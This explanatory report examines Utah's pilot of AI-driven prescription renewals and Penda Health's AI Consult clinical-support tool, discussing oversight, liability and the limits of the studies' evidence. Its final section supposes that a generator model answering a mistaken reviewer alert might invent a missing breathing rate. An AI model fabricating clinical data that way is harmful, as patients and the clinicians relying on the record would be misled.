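The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the pilot only after it had begun. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this assessment can stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

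Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told Perrone that a patient's situation has often changed after six months. He was particularly concerned about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks. An automatic renewal removes that opportunity, even when the renewal itself is right.

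The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was already operating safely because medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and a physician was reviewing every renewal. The state also invited the board to look at the data and help assess future proposals.

That answer is reasonable for the first phase, but it does not address the board's objection to the later phases, because the pilot is meant to test whether renewals can go ahead without a physician's prior approval. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards, including continued physician oversight.

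Responsibility for mistakes was another weak point. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The policy office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now says that patients keep their usual legal remedies and that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name. But the original agreement protects that physician from state discipline merely for being named as the prescriber of a renewal made in reliance on the AI, so the name does not prove that a doctor considered the case.

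### The pilot in late 2026

Seven months after the launch, Doctronic's renewals were still in the first phase. The company's other chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that "the AI is still doing all the work" while doctors remained involved. Perrone reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare describes a second phase in which the company would check 10% of cases, a much lighter review than the one in the original agreement.

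The state has removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. The agreement's first term ran to October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision from the policy office.

Utah has meanwhile expanded the overall programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October it included Legion Health, August AI and Nolla Health, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Nolla's system may diagnose mild acne and treat it with a few creams and gels. This is a new treatment decision, but the drugs are fairly low-risk, and the system must block or escalate cases that are severe or involve pregnancy.

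### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to read the clinician's notes during a visit, including the symptoms, test orders, diagnosis and treatment. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own procedures. This matters because advice that suits an American hospital may require a test or drug that the clinic does not have, or leave out an illness that is common in Nairobi.

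The tool works in the background and returns one of three signals. Green means it found no concern. Yellow marks a less serious point, which the clinician can choose to read. Red marks a possible danger to the patient, and the clinician has to look at it before going on but can still reject the advice. Because only red alerts interrupt the clinician, false alarms cause less disruption.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians looked for errors in the records of a sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

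These are relative reductions. The study estimates that across all of Penda's clinics the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000. If Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, that is 5.5 fewer diagnostic errors and 7.3 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits. These figures also imply that the physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half, so most of the errors remained when clinicians used it.

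Penda had to encourage clinicians to use the tool, through coaching and feedback, because making it available was not enough. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from between 35% and 40% to about 20%. That drop shows clinicians changed what they wrote in response to the alerts. But the same model issued the alerts and determined whether they were resolved, so the independent physicians' ratings are better evidence that care improved.

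In the group with AI Consult, 3.8% of patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Fewer errors and healthier patients

A randomised trial published in 2026 examined that question in 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Its primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This account does not include the trial's result, so what follows makes no assumption about whether AI Consult reduced treatment failure.

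The trial's main addition to the earlier study is its outcome, treatment failure, which does not depend on how complete the notes are. The 2025 ratings depended on medical records, and AI Consult changes how clinicians write those records. For example, a clinician who always asks about drug allergies but seldom notes the answer might start noting it after a few alerts. A physician who reads the record would then find fewer omissions, although the patient receives the same care.

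Improvements in care can also leave outcomes unchanged. Many people who visit a primary care clinic have infections that clear up without treatment, so a patient with a cold recovers even if the clinician prescribes a useless antibiotic. Other patients are prescribed the right drug but stop taking it or cannot afford it. Some mistakes do harm only much later. Poor treatment of high blood pressure may cause a stroke in ten years but will rarely show up as a treatment failure in two weeks.

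A hypothetical calculation shows how a trial could miss a benefit to patients even if the tool prevents many errors. Suppose AI Consult prevents 7.3 treatment errors per 100 visits, and one in 20 of those errors would have made treatment fail. The tool would then prevent about 0.4 failures per 100 visits. If treatment normally fails in 5% of cases and the trial divided its patients equally, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. The trial could easily miss a benefit of 0.4 points, which would mean about 1,500 fewer treatment failures a year at a chain with 400,000 annual visits.

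A trial of this size can therefore rule out a large effect on short-term failure more easily than a small one. It would also provide little evidence about rare disasters. If the tool prevented one death in 20,000 visits, the trial would probably include no such case. A hospital should not assume that a 13% fall in errors means a 13% fall in harm, but error ratings remain useful for finding what to fix, particularly when physicians grade each error's severity.

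Utah's figures have the same gap, because they measure how often physicians agree with Doctronic's system, not patients' health. A patient may still bleed after a renewal that both consider appropriate, or go without medicine for a week after an escalation that both consider overcautious. To learn which happens more often, Utah would need to follow patients and compare them with similar people who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

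### From reviewing clinicians to reviewing models

The Kenyan study is evidence that a language model can usefully identify faults in work it did not produce. It is weaker evidence that one model can do the same for another model's work, because two language models often make the same mistakes. Clinicians' mistakes often come from haste, fatigue or an unfamiliar disease, which need not cause a model to make the same mistakes.

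The clinician can also get information that the model lacks. If AI Consult warns that a child's breathing rate is missing, the clinician can count the breaths. If the tool suggests pneumonia, the clinician can listen to the child's chest and reject the suggestion. A generator that receives the same alert has only the text in its input, unless the system lets it ask the patient or order a test. It may change a correct answer in response to a mistaken alert, or invent the missing breathing rate.

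A model doesn't get alert fatigue, so a generator model might act on more of a reviewer model's valid warnings than Penda's clinicians did. Whether patients would benefit depends on how many warnings are valid and how many of the generator's errors the reviewer would also make. The Kenyan study measured neither for model-to-model review, because the reviewed work came from people. A trial would have to give some patients the generator's answers alone and others the reviewed answers, then follow both groups.
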